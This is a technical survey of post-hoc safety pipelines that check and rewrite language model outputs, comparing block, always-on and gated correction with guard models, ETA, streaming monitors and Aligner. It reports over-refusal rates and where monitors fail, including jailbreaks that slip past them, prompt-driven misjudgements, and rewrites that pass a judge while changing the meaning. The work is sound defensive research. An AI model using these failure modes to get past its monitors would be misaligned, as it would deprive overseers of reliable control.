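# Checking and Correcting Unsafe Language Model Outputs: One Stage or Two?

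## What a post-hoc safety pipeline does

A post-hoc safety pipeline checks responses after a language model has written them and blocks or rewrites harmful ones before the user sees them. Unlike safety training, it does not change the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine what the model writes. In this report, "base model" means the model that writes the original response, whether or not it has had safety training. Every pipeline needs a checker, which determines whether a response is harmful, and most also have a corrector, which rewrites a response to remove the harm. Some existing systems check and correct in a single stage, while others use two.

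### Four designs

Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot for a message to frighten a tenant into leaving, and the base model writes, "Be out by Sunday or your things go on the street. I know where you work."

Under check and block, a checker flags this response and the landlord receives a stock refusal. This removes the threat but also any help with the dispute behind it.

Always-on correction has no separate checker, so every response goes to the corrector. The corrector might turn this one into a message that states the rent owed and proposes a date to talk. If the landlord had asked for a polite rent reminder, the corrector would receive that response too and would have to copy it out unchanged. *Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained a model for this. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) tries a simpler version, giving OpenAI's GPT-4o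 each response with an instruction to keep it if it is safe and rewrite it if not.

Gated correction runs the checker first, then runs the corrector only on the outputs the checker flags. The corrector rewrites the landlord's threat, but he receives the polite reminder as the base model wrote it.

A combined model gives the verdict and writes the correction in a single output. One example is granite-aligner, a two-billion-parameter model described in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (Azmat, Abbas and colleagues, 2025). Its prompt instructs it to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the response is harmful, then give a corrected version after "Yes" or the original after "No".

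An always-on corrector also makes a judgment, but doesn't output it explicitly. When Azmat and colleagues prompted two such correctors for a yes-or-no verdict, the models mostly rewrote the response instead, so the researchers had to infer the verdict from how closely the output resembled the input.

### The gating rule

Gated correction fits in two lines:

> output = y, if E(x, y) < τ
>
> output = C(x, y), if E(x, y) ≥ τ

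Here x is the user's request and y is the base model's response. E(x, y) is the checker's score for that response, assumed here to run from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more harmful. The threshold τ (tau) is the score at which the operator wants the system to step in, and C(x, y) is the corrector's rewrite. If the response to the landlord scores 0.9 and τ is 0.5, he receives C(x, y).

The other designs are variations on this rule. Always-on correction sets τ to 0, so every response goes to the corrector. Check and block replaces C(x, y) with a fixed refusal. A combined model follows the same rule, but one set of weights produces both E and C, and the correction comes after the verdict and can depend on it.

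The checker takes x as well as y because the same words can be harmless in one exchange and threatening in another. "I know where you work" is a threat here, but it would be an ordinary remark from someone who has offered to drop off a parcel. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for judging the question and answer together.

Pipelines differ in whether a high score marks a good or a bad output. *Aligners* (Ngweta, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses a score on which 1 means well aligned, so its corrector runs when the score falls below 0.5.

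Some systems also check the rewrite. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, run each rewrite through the same filter once and block it if it is still flagged. *PolicyMem* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a loop that allows several attempts before falling back on a refusal. A re-check shows only that the output passes the checker. As Hu and colleagues point out, a harmful response that the filter fails to flag still reaches the user, rewritten or not.

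### Why work after generation, and at what price

Ngweta and colleagues set out to avoid the expense of retraining, which has to start again for every model and every new criterion. Retraining can also make a model worse at its main task, and *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) gives this trade-off as a reason to keep correction separate. A corrector that reads only text needs no access to the base model's weights, so it also works on commercial models. In *Aligner*, Ji and colleagues trained each corrector once and ran it on the output of 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

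Separation also lets an operator change policy without modifying the base model. How easy that is depends on where the policy is stored. *Case as Judge* (2026) uses a store of labelled past cases that vote on similar new ones, and the operator changes the policy by updating the labels. Bei and colleagues give every written policy its own entry, although a new entry still needs some training on examples. A policy in a prompt is simpler to edit, but *Case as Judge* warns that small changes in wording can alter decisions about the same content.

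Another advantage of checking the response rather than the request is that the base model may already have handled the request safely. Hu and colleagues tested the same filter on requests and on responses, using a benchmark of 1,250 conversations with a deliberately high share of harmful content. Filtering responses left 86% of turns with a safe and relevant answer, compared with 48% for filtering requests. However, users would have seen a harmful response in 2.4% of turns with response filtering, compared with 1.3% with request filtering.

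The most visible drawback is delay. A corrector usually has to wait for the full response, and a system that re-checks rewrites cannot show any part of a rewrite until the check is done. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) presents a checker that scores each token (a word or piece of a word) as it appears, taking 0.37 milliseconds per token, so software can stop a response midway. This is more useful for blocking than for correction, because the landlord may have read the first threat by the time the response stops.

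Hu and colleagues found that sorting and rewriting a flagged response took 0.47 seconds on average with small components, and 13.8 seconds when a large language model did the sorting. Neither figure includes the original generation or the filter calls. In the faster set-up, only 9.6% of turns needed a rewrite, so the average over all turns was 0.045 seconds. The practical argument for a gate is that an always-on corrector would spend the full time on every response, even though most were fine.

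Extra models also take up memory, and each must process the conversation from the beginning. Campbell and colleagues reduce this overhead by building the checker and correctors as adapters, small sets of added weights that run on the base model and reuse its earlier computation. This design is less portable because the operator needs access to the base model's weights and loses the speed gain if the adapters handle another model's output.

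A post-hoc pipeline also adds new ways to fail. The checker can miss the landlord's threat or flag the polite reminder. The corrector can leave harm in or take something useful out. Hu and colleagues found that some rewrites on topics close to self-harm omitted information about crisis support. If the base model can also take actions, a check on its response may come too late, because it may already have emailed the threat.

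Steering a model while it writes can work better than correcting its output afterward. In tests with images and text, *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* reports that a GPT-4o rewriter improved on the base model but did less well than the paper's own steering method. The rewriter was a simple prompted baseline, so we can infer little from this result about trained correctors.

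### Where the designs came from

Critique-and-revise became prominent as a training method. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model write a response, criticise it against a written principle and revise it, then trained the model on the revisions. This changed the model's weights, so it was a forerunner of post-hoc correction rather than an instance of it. Other researchers have since used similar prompts only at answering time, as Ji and colleagues did for a comparison in *Aligner*.

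Checkers developed separately in content moderation, where services such as Google's Perspective API already scored single pieces of text. In 2023, *BeaverTails* introduced a classifier trained on question-answer pairs, and Inan and colleagues at Meta released Llama Guard, a language model that classifies both requests and responses. Trained correctors followed in 2024 with *Aligner*, which runs on every response, and a system from Ngweta and colleagues, which uses small classifiers to decide when to run its correctors. Later work has not settled on one design. Granite-aligner merged checking and correcting in 2025, while the 2026 systems from Hu, Bei, Campbell and their respective colleagues all keep a distinct checking step.

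### Metrics

| Metric | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Harmful responses that the checker flags | All harmful responses |
| Precision | Flagged responses that are in fact harmful | All flagged responses |
| False-positive rate | Safe responses that the checker flags | All safe responses |
| Attack success rate | Harmful requests that end in a harmful response reaching the user | All harmful requests |
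| Over-refusal rate | Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and end in a refusal | All such harmless requests |
| Win rate | Corrected responses that judges prefer to the original | All pairs that the judges compare |

Recall, precision and the false-positive rate describe only the checker, and none is enough on its own. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in which OpenAI's Moderation API had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.05, which means that nearly everything it flagged was unsafe but it missed about 95% of the unsafe content.

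Precision also depends on how common harmful responses are. The checker that Ji and colleagues trained on the *PKU-SafeRLHF* data had a recall of 0.94, a false-positive rate of 0.0765 and a precision of 0.91 on its test set. Those figures suggest that a little under half the test responses were unsafe. If the same recall and false-positive rate held on 10,000 everyday responses, of which 100 were harmful, the checker would flag 94 of the harmful ones and about 757 of the 9,900 safe ones, for a precision of roughly 11%. A gated corrector would then run mostly on responses that needed no correction.

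Attack success rate and over-refusal measure the whole system. They are best reported together, because a system that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate of zero. Azmat and colleagues split attack success into passive, where the user makes the harmful request directly, and active, where the user adds a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the model's safety training.

Win rate compares each rewrite only with its original. A rewrite that softens the landlord's threat may be preferred to the original and still be a threat, so a high win rate does not show that the harm is gone.

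### Benchmarks

Some benchmarks supply labeled responses. The checker reads each response and researchers compare its verdict with the label, so no base model or corrector has to run. Other benchmarks supply only requests. The base model answers them, the pipeline checks the answers and corrects them where needed, and a person or another model grades the final responses.

*BeaverTails* is the main source of labelled responses. Ji and colleagues collected safety labels for 333,963 question-answer pairs across 14 categories of harm, with answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. About 55% of the pairs are labelled unsafe. The annotators agreed on the safety label about 82% of the time, so disagreement among them accounts for part of a checker's measured error on this dataset.

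In this literature, "SafeRLHF" usually means data from the related *PKU-SafeRLHF* collection. Ji and colleagues used both human and AI annotation to label 265,000 pairs in the collection, with 19 harm categories and three severity levels.

One weakness of labelled sets is that the prompt alone can reveal the label. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports that a streaming checker trained on conventional data learned to judge the prompt instead of the response and handled only 13.9% of matched safe and unsafe response pairs correctly.

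XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues (2023), tests for over-refusal. It contains 250 safe requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. An extension, XSTest-response, adds model responses labeled for harm and refusal, so it can also be used to benchmark checkers. OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues (2024), tests for over-refusal on a larger scale, with 80,000 harmless requests that look harmful and a smaller set of harmful ones as a control.

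The remaining benchmarks focus on harmful requests. HarmfulQA, by Bhardwaj and Poria (2023), contains ChatGPT-generated questions on ten topics, along with paired safe and harmful conversations. HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues (2024), lists 510 harmful behaviours for comparing attacks and defences, and uses a classifier to decide whether an output carries out the behaviour. StrongREJECT, by Souly and colleagues (2024), has 313 forbidden requests and a finer grader, which considers how specific and convincing an answer is as well as whether the model refused, so a vague answer to a dangerous question scores low. WildJailbreak, by Jiang and colleagues (2024), is mainly a training set of about 262,000 prompt-response pairs, with a separate test portion. It includes harmful and harmless requests in both plain and jailbreak styles, so its test portion can measure both attack success and over-refusal.

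Readers cannot always tell from a benchmark's name whether it was used to test checking or correction. Azmat and colleagues used the labelled responses in BeaverTails to score checkers, then used only the questions to score correction.

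## How the checker reaches a verdict

The gating rule treats the checker as one function, E(x, y), which turns a request and a response into a score. To build that function, developers have to choose what text the checker reads, what counts as harm, how to compute the score and where to put the threshold.

### Request, response or both

A checker that reads only the request can flag a request that the base model would have handled safely. It can also miss a jailbreak that hides a harmful request in a word puzzle or a piece of code, because the harm is then plain only in the answer.

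In *FreoStream*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested a small guard model (a classifier trained to detect unsafe text), Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, on the request alone and on the request with the response. GPT-4o answered harmful requests that the researchers had rewritten with four jailbreak methods. On average, 55.7% of the attacks succeeded when the guard read only the request, and 30.3% when it also read the response. Reading the response also reduced over-refusal from 26.2% to 17.1%. However, it slightly increased attack success against WordGame, a jailbreak that disguises key words. With DeepSeek-R1 as the base model, a different guard, YuFeng-XGuard, halved attack success by reading the response but over-refused a little more often.

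A checker that reads both the prompt and the response can still judge the prompt when it should judge the response. *HaloGuard 2.0* reported this for a streaming checker, and Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, measured it across eight families of guard model. They paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. The verdict should not have changed, since the response was the same. With the unsafe prompt, however, the share of responses flagged as unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and by 31 points for WildGuard, a guard from 2024. It hardly changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate templates for judging prompts and responses. In a gated pipeline, these errors send responses to the corrector even though the base model had already handled a bad request well.

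### Defining harm

A trained checker learns its definition of harm from labelled examples, so that definition depends heavily on the annotators' instructions. For *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji and colleagues defined three levels of severity alongside their 19 categories. Minor harm is short-term, and the person recovers without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and requires government or professional intervention. Severe harm often affects whole groups and requires a national or international response.

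The checker trained on these labels separated safe from unsafe pairs with 93% accuracy, but it was weaker on finer distinctions. It found only 47% of the pairs at the lowest severity level and identified exactly the right categories 71.3% of the time. It made category errors partly because some categories overlap. Economic crime and white-collar crime, for instance, often apply to the same pair. If a pipeline passed the category to the corrector along with the flag, the corrector would fairly often start from a wrong or incomplete description.

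Written definitions also have to cover awkward cases, such as a response that opens with a warning and then gives the instructions. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares how often models refuse harmful requests in English and in Somali, counts such a response as compliance, but it counts a refusal that adds only harmless general context as a refusal. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) also treats a warning followed by instructions as compliance and calls it "safety-washed compliance".

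A response can comply with a request without being harmful, though. The polite rent reminder complies with the landlord's request as fully as the threat does. Compliance labels work in these studies because the researchers already know which requests are harmful. A checker in a live pipeline also has to determine whether the request is harmful.

### From score to verdict

Most guard models are language models fine-tuned to output a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". The score is the probability the model assigns to "unsafe", and the usual threshold is 0.5.

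That default can make a good checker perform poorly. Lek and colleagues report two measures for each guard. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, reflects how well the scores rank harmful items above safe ones across all thresholds. F1 combines precision and recall at a single threshold, here 0.5. On response pairs from SafeRLHF, Google's ShieldGemma 2B had an AUPRC of 90.9 out of 100 and an F1 of 26.2. These figures imply that the model ranked the responses well but gave most of the harmful ones a score below 0.5. An operator with some labelled examples could recover much of the lost recall by lowering the threshold τ, without changing the model. Lek and colleagues kept 0.5 for every guard because the best threshold depends on how common harmful content will be, which operators often do not know.

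Thresholds are also easier to set when the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the responses with a score of 0.9 are harmful. The usual measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. This error averaged 0.138 over seven datasets for the largest Qwen3Guard and 0.088 for LLaDA-Guard, which Lek and colleagues built. They also found that several guards jump from low to near-certain scores as soon as a suspicious phrase appears. When most scores are close to 0 or 1, moving τ from 0.5 to 0.7 changes few verdicts.

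### Guard classifiers, reward models and prompted judges

Guard classifiers have improved quickly. In the *PKU-SafeRLHF* test, Llama Guard had a recall of 0.59 and its successor reached 0.87. The table gives more recent results from Lek and colleagues, with WildGuard as an older comparison. The F1 columns are based on labelled responses. The last column is based on prompts alone, all harmless but alarmingly worded, such as "how to kill a mosquito".

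| Guard model | SafeRLHF (F1) | BeaverTails (F1) | XSTest-response (F1) | Harmless prompts passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B (2024) | 92.4 | 84.1 | 94.7 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B (2025) | 88.9 | 86.4 | 88.6 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B (2025) | 89.6 | 86.7 | 91.6 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (2025) | 89.7 | 86.6 | 92.1 | 80.2 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B (2026) | 93.0 | 82.2 | 92.8 | 87.9 |

None of these guards is best on every dataset. The largest Qwen3Guard is more than ten times the size of the smallest but does barely better on BeaverTails, perhaps because that dataset's annotators disagreed with each other. Size helps more with harmless prompts, of which the smallest version flags almost a third and the largest about a fifth. All the data are in English and labeled only as safe or unsafe, so the table gives little evidence of how the guards perform in other languages or under operators'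 own policies.

A reward model is a different kind of checker. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which one is preferred, and it outputs a single number for how good a response is. A low number might mean that the response is dangerous, but it might also mean that it is dull or off topic. The scale has no natural cut-off, so developers have to find a threshold by experiment.

The remaining option is to give a general-purpose model written criteria and ask it for a verdict. This needs no training data, and it handles cases that keyword matching gets wrong, like the warning followed by instructions. But the verdicts need checking. For *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the researchers first tried their judge, Claude Opus 4.7, on 100 responses and audited its reasons. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to rate 34 of 800 request-response pairs because of its own safety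 training, and a researcher labelled those by hand. A live pipeline has nobody to do that, so the operator has to decide in advance whether a missing verdict counts as a flag. Treating it as safe would be unwise, since the judge is most likely to refuse to rate the worst material.

### ETA: two checks before any correction

Evaluating Then Aligning, or *ETA* (Ding, Li and Zhang, 2024), is the clearest early example of a system that checks first and corrects afterwards. It was designed for vision-language models, which take an image and a text request and answer in text. Attackers can get around these models' safety training by putting the harmful content in the image and keeping the text innocuous. ETA requires no new training. It combines two existing models as checkers, then has the base model answer again under supervision.

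The image check runs before generation. It uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in the same space, so that a picture and a matching description lie close together. ETA compares the image with a prompt that lists common kinds of unsafe content:

> S_pre = max(cos(image vector, harm-prompt vector), 0)
>
> flag the image if S_pre ≥ 0.16

The response check runs after generation and uses a text-only reward model, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B. Here a higher score is better, so the inequality points the other way:

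> S_post = reward model's score for the response
>
> flag the response if S_post ≤ 0.06

ETA gives this reward model a fixed request for a response "without any safety issues" in place of the user's question. With the original question, the model could score a refusal below a harmful answer when a harmless-looking question came with a harmful image, because the refusal would look unhelpful. The replacement avoids that error but removes the context that *BeaverTails* argued for, so a remark like "I know where you work" could pass as harmless.

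Correction runs only when both checks raise a flag. Otherwise the user gets the original response. Ding and colleagues compared this rule with the alternatives on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model. The unsafe rate below is the share of 265 harmful requests that ended in an unsafe response, as judged by a separate guard model. TextVQA is an ordinary test of questions about text in images. The paper does not define its "mis-evaluation" rate, but it appears to be the share of harmless items that the checks flagged.

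| When correction runs | Unsafe rate (%) | TextVQA accuracy (%) | Mis-evaluation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 46.0 | 58.2 | – |
| Image flagged | 12.5 | 55.5 | 4.4 |
| Response flagged | 13.2 | 57.6 | 1.8 |
| Either flagged | 11.7 | 55.1 | 6.0 |
| Both flagged (ETA) | 17.0 | 58.2 | 0.3 |

Requiring both flags can lower recall and the false-positive rate but cannot raise either, because both checks must now flag a response. How far each falls depends on how often the checks agree. The trade-off was favourable for ETA. Compared with correcting on either flag, requiring both kept about 85% of the reduction in unsafe responses and cut mistaken flags roughly eighteenfold. Of the 265 requests, 45 still produced unsafe responses, instead of 31. The two checks also make some of the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, both would wrongly flag about 0.08% of items, a quarter of the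 observed rate.

The rule works well for a request such as "How to prevent such crimes?" next to a violent picture. The image check flags the picture, but the response check doesn't flag the helpful answer, so ETA delivers it unchanged. The rule is weaker when someone attaches a harmless photograph to a harmful question, because the image check doesn't flag the photograph and ETA delivers the response however low its reward score. With no image, ETA relies on the response check alone.

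When both checks flag, the base model starts its answer again in two overlapping steps. ETA first fixes the opening words, "As an AI assistant," which makes a cautious answer more likely. By itself this is not enough, because the model often declines and then continues with "However" and the harmful content. So ETA also supervises what follows, sentence by sentence. The model proposes five candidates for each sentence, and ETA keeps the one with the highest value of

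> α × (CLIP similarity between sentence and image) + (reward score of the whole response so far)

The CLIP term favours sentences relevant to the picture. Its weight α is 0 for the first sentence and 1/i for the i-th sentence after that, so safety counts for more as the response gets longer. Each step alone left about 31% or 32% of responses to the same 265 requests unsafe, and together they left 17% unsafe.

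ETA mostly outperformed ECSO, an earlier method in which the model checks its own response and, if it finds a problem, replaces the image with a caption and answers again. Against an attack that combined a doctored image with a text suffix, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe responses 97.5% of the time with neither method, 95% with ECSO and 22.5% with ETA. ECSO did better in one comparison, on a larger LLaVA model with harmful text printed in the image. ETA added about 0.1 seconds per response on everyday benchmarks, where it rarely had to correct anything. GPT-4-Turbo rated ETA's answers at least as helpful as the base model's in 96.6% of cases, but that figure includes ties, which should cover every response that ETA leaves unchanged.

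Nearly all of the improvement on that attack came from ETA's correction. Ding and colleagues ran a hybrid that kept ECSO's self-assessment and used ETA's correction. Its unsafe rate was 25%, so ETA's checker accounted for only 2.5 points of the gain. Every rate they report for this attack is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 test cases, so the difference may be a single response. On a second base model the checker made a larger difference, lowering the unsafe rate from 32.5% to 25%.

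ETA's checking and correcting stages are also not fully separate, because the same reward model flags a response and then chooses the sentences of its replacement. A blind spot in that model would affect both stages.

### Checking while the response is being written

Streaming guards, like the one in *HaloGuard 2.0*, judge each token as it appears. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, show why an ordinary checker does this badly. They trained a seven-billion-parameter detector on complete responses. It wrongly flagged about 7% of benign responses when it judged them whole, and 37% when it gave a verdict after each token. Each extra verdict is another chance for a false alarm, and the detector had not been trained on partial responses.

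The Streaming Content Monitor learns from labels on individual tokens as well as on whole responses. It stops a response once k tokens have scored above a threshold, so the operator can adjust k as well as the threshold. As k increases from 1 to 10, precision rises from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall falls from about 0.99 to 0.91. A children's service might choose a low k and accept more false alarms. With k tuned on separate data, the seven-billion-parameter version wrongly flagged 2.3% of benign responses and caught 97% of harmful ones, on average after the first 18% of the text.

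That 18% probably makes the method look better than it is. In the dataset, which Li and colleagues built, almost all harmful responses follow harmful prompts, and most benign responses follow benign prompts. Classifying each response only by whether its prompt was harmful would get about 79% right before the first word appeared.

A streaming guard judges a response without seeing the rest of it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a guard that stops at the word "overdose" in a passage about preventing one. A response can also begin innocently and become harmful later. When the streaming guard in their system, FreoStream, flags a token, a second component built on the same small model predicts a summary of the remaining text, reasons about the whole response and gives its own verdict. The system stops the response only if both verdicts are unsafe.

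This is the same rule ETA uses, and it had a similar effect. With GPT-4o as the base model, adding the second verdict cut over-refusal from 28.7% to 7.2%, while attack success rose only from 12.0% to 12.5%. The prediction can be wrong, and the base model keeps writing while the second component runs, so the user may see more of a harmful response before it stops. A streaming flag is also an awkward starting point for a corrector, because a partial response gives it less to preserve.

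### Finding the harmful words

All the checkers so far deliver a verdict or a number. LLaDA-Guard can also indicate which words were responsible. It builds on a masked diffusion model, a language model that fills in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. To judge a response, it hides a random 15% of the words and measures how well it can predict them if the label is "unsafe", then does the same with the label "safe". The score is the difference:

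> s = log p(response | request, unsafe) − log p(response | request, safe)

If s is above zero, the unsafe label explains the response better and LLaDA-Guard flags it. Because the score comes from the words of the response, the request has less influence on it. In the test with 250 fixed safe responses, an unsafe prompt raised the share that LLaDA-Guard flagged by 6 percentage points, compared with 42 for Qwen3Guard. LLaDA-Guard requires more computation because it averages over three random selections of hidden words for each label, while an ordinary guard needs a single pass.

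LLaDA-Guard locates the harm by hiding one word at a time and recalculating s. The words that lower s most when hidden are the most likely to be harmful. The model can then blank them out and fill the gaps under the "safe" label, so the checker can also serve as a rudimentary corrector.

Lek and colleagues tested this on prompts, not responses, and present it as a proof of concept. When the most editing was allowed, Qwen3Guard accepted 60.7% of the rewritten prompts as safe, averaged over three datasets. The rate ranged from 99% on XSTest to 17% on OpenAI's moderation data. When they used other guards' attention patterns to choose the words, between 41% and 52% of rewrites passed, so LLaDA-Guard's choice of words seems to be informative.

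However, a rewrite can pass the judge without keeping the original meaning. In one example, "describe the best ways to cause the end of the world" became "describe the best ways to understand the concept of the universe", which is safe but unrelated. The method is also better suited to harm confined to a few words. No single word in "I know where you work" is threatening, and hiding any one of them may not change the score much. A corrector could use the highlighted words to decide where to look, but it would still need the whole exchange to know what to write.

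### Blocking without correcting

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block the text they flag rather than repair it. The version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) has one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output, and the instructions for both concern conversations about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares this setup with newer ones, including an "exchange" classifier that reads input and output together. The version for production use starts with a linear probe, a classifier that works on the model's internal activations and needs very little compute. A second stage, which needs more compute, combines the probe with an exchange classifier. Of the four systems compared, this version had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts by human testers and was the most efficient.

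A good reason to block a response about chemical weapons rather than rewrite it is that a corrector might delete the explicit instructions but leave in a quantity or temperature that still helps. A fixed refusal contains nothing from the original response. Blocking also means the developer doesn't need a second generative model, which would add delay and give attackers another target.

Under check and block, people who trigger the classifier by mistake, such as a student with an ordinary question about reagents, get no answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers blocked a further 3.4% of chemistry-related user queries, beyond those the model itself refused, and treats these as false positives. A good corrector might have returned the answers to these queries nearly intact.

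## How the corrector rewrites a response

A corrector has to write new text for each response instead of returning a fixed refusal, so it must learn what to change and what to leave alone. The two trained correctors from 2024, Aligner and the system from Ngweta and colleagues, both learn this from pairs of original and corrected answers, but they get the pairs in different ways.

### Training on corrected answers

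In *Aligner*, Ji and colleagues trained a separate language model on triples of a question, an original answer and a corrected answer. They collected 27,000 questions and had several open models answer them, which gave 57,000 question-answer pairs. GPT-4 corrected about 43% of the pairs, paid annotators corrected 27%, and Llama2-70B-Chat corrected 7%. The paper does not account for the rest, which probably include answers that needed no correction. The final training set had 50,000 triples.

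GPT-4 and Llama2-70B-Chat were prompted to change the answer as little as possible, and not at all if it was already harmless. The human annotators had the broader task of writing a harmless answer first, then a correction that was also helpful. Aligner is likewise prompted to make the answer "more helpful and harmless", so it is meant to do more than remove harm.

The training is ordinary fine-tuning with the original answer added to the input. If x is the question, y the original answer and c the corrected one, the loss is

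> L = −(average over all triples of log μ(c | x, y))

where μ(c | x, y) is the probability that the corrector assigns to the corrected answer. The base model does not appear in this formula, and Ji and colleagues explain why it doesn't need to. The pipeline could arrive at c from any answer y′ that the base model might write, so the total probability of delivering c is a sum over all of them. That sum is at least as large as any single term:

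> P(c | x) = Σ μ(c | x, y′) π(y′ | x) ≥ μ(c | x, y) π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the base model writes y. Taking logarithms and reversing the signs gives

> −log P(c | x) ≤ −log μ(c | x, y) − log π(y | x)

The last term does not depend on the corrector, so training can ignore it and reduce the other term, which makes the whole pipeline more likely to deliver the corrected answer. But if the base model would rarely have written y, the last term is large and the inequality guarantees little. Only tests can show whether one corrector works on many base models.

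### Copying before correcting

A corrector that runs on every answer must return good ones unchanged, so Ji and colleagues first taught Aligner to copy. In a warm-up phase, they gave it questions with answers and trained it to reproduce each answer. They then trained it on corrected answers. The idea comes from residual networks, image-recognition models in which each block of layers learns a change to its input instead of an entirely new output.

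The warm-ups tested used 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the training data. Warming up improved the final results on BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, but the best amount of data was hard to determine without more training runs.

Ji and colleagues also compared the trained model's internal activations when it copied an answer with those when it corrected one, and extracted a direction that separated the two. In the two examples they show, the difference appeared mainly in the early layers. Adding the direction to the activations at different strengths moved the output from a plain copy to a heavy rewrite, and the number of edits rose almost linearly with the strength. So something like a graded judgment of whether the answer needs correcting seems to form before most of the rewriting.

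### Is correcting easier than answering?

Ji and colleagues argue that a small model can correct a much larger one because the original answer already contains the knowledge. The corrector can concentrate on what is acceptable instead of working out how to answer the question.

Ngweta and colleagues express the same idea in a simple mathematical model. They represent a language model's output as a vector made up of content and several styles:

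> φ(x) = f(x) + θ₁T₁(x) + … + θ_K T_K(x)

The content f(x) is hard to learn because it includes everything the model knows. Each T_k(x) is a style, such as politeness, and the weight θ_k sets how strong that style is. A corrector receives φ(x) and only has to learn the style it should add. In a simulation with 100-dimensional inputs, 500 examples were enough to train the correctors but too few to learn f(x). The simulation treated each style as a fixed shift, though, so the result shows that the argument is consistent but is little evidence about real text.

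The argument is weakest when the content itself is the problem. The landlord's threat would still be a threat in polite language, and correcting a false answer requires a fact that the corrector may not have. Results from both systems fit this. Ngweta and colleagues trained separate correctors for ethics, helpfulness and factual accuracy. When the correctors were built on Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, GPT-4 preferred the ethics corrector's output to the uncorrected answers of three larger models 73% to 76% of the time. The range was 82% to 86% for the helpfulness corrector but only 50% to 57% for the factual corrector, and a factual corrector built on the older GPT-2 Large did worse than no correction. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the seven-billion-parameter Aligner improved the weak Alpaca-7B by 11.8% but made GPT-4 slightly less reliable.

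### Aligner's tests on 11 base models

Ji and colleagues built Aligners with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters and used them to correct answers from 11 base models. Those base models are now several generations old, so the results are evidence about the method, not a guide to current models.

The reported gains are net win rates, calculated by subtracting losses from wins and dividing by all comparisons, including ties. If the correction wins 30 comparisons, loses 10 and ties 60, the gain is 20%.

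The table shows the seven-billion-parameter Aligner's gains, averaged over BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, and the average answer length before and after correction.

| Base model | Helpfulness gain (%) | Harmlessness gain (%) | Length before | Length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 17 | 27 | 80 | 128 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9 | 8 | 68 | 92 |
| Claude 2 | 64 | 36 | 26 | 90 |
| Beaver-7B | 15 | 9 | 121 | 101 |
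| Alpaca-7B | 37 | 59 | 67 | 66 |
| Vicuna-7B | 19 | 23 | 164 | 161 |
| Vicuna-13B | 30 | 18 | 148 | 152 |
| Vicuna-33B | 25 | 45 | 109 | 103 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 7 | 15 | 269 | 202 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 18 | 19 | 263 | 193 |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | −1 | 3 | 286 | 210 |

Across the 11 models, helpfulness rose by an average of 21.9% and harmlessness by 23.8%. The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure for helpfulness, 68.9%. This matches the average on two other datasets, one of emotional conversations and one of dialogue summaries, neither of which tests harmful requests.

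Six of the 11 models had also supplied answers for the training data. Their average harmlessness gain was about 30%, compared with 17% for the other five. Answers from models not used in training may be harder to correct, but the six include Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training and the most room to improve.

GPT-4 did much of the judging, and its prompt discouraged ties, which could turn trivial differences into wins and losses. Human judges in a blind test of the smallest Aligner mostly agreed with GPT-4, with harmlessness gains within four points of GPT-4's on all four base models tested.

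Ji and colleagues also tried two ways of prompting the base models to revise their own answers. With GPT-4, Aligner improved harmlessness more than either method did (27% compared with 10% and 15%), but it improved helpfulness the least. With Llama2-13B-Chat, prompts from Constitutional AI improved harmlessness more than Aligner did. The paper's claim that Aligner beats these methods on both measures therefore holds for only some base models.

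### Rewriting answers that were already safe

The lengths in the table suggest how often Aligner changed answers that needed no correction. Ji and colleagues do not say which Aligner or which questions produced these figures, or give a unit, which could be words or tokens. The proportions should be similar in either unit. GPT-4's answers grew by about 60% and Claude 2's more than tripled in length, while Llama2-70B-Chat's shrank by about a quarter. Aligner lengthened short answers and shortened long ones, so it may have been moving them towards the typical length of its training examples.

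Aligner removed a quarter of the text from Llama2-70B-Chat's answers, and much of that editing must have been to safe answers. Most of the answers were already safe, which is why harmlessness improved by only about 3%. If Aligner had copied the safe answers unchanged, the average length would have stayed almost the same. The answers it altered must have made up at least a quarter of the text, and probably far more, since it would rarely have deleted an entire answer.

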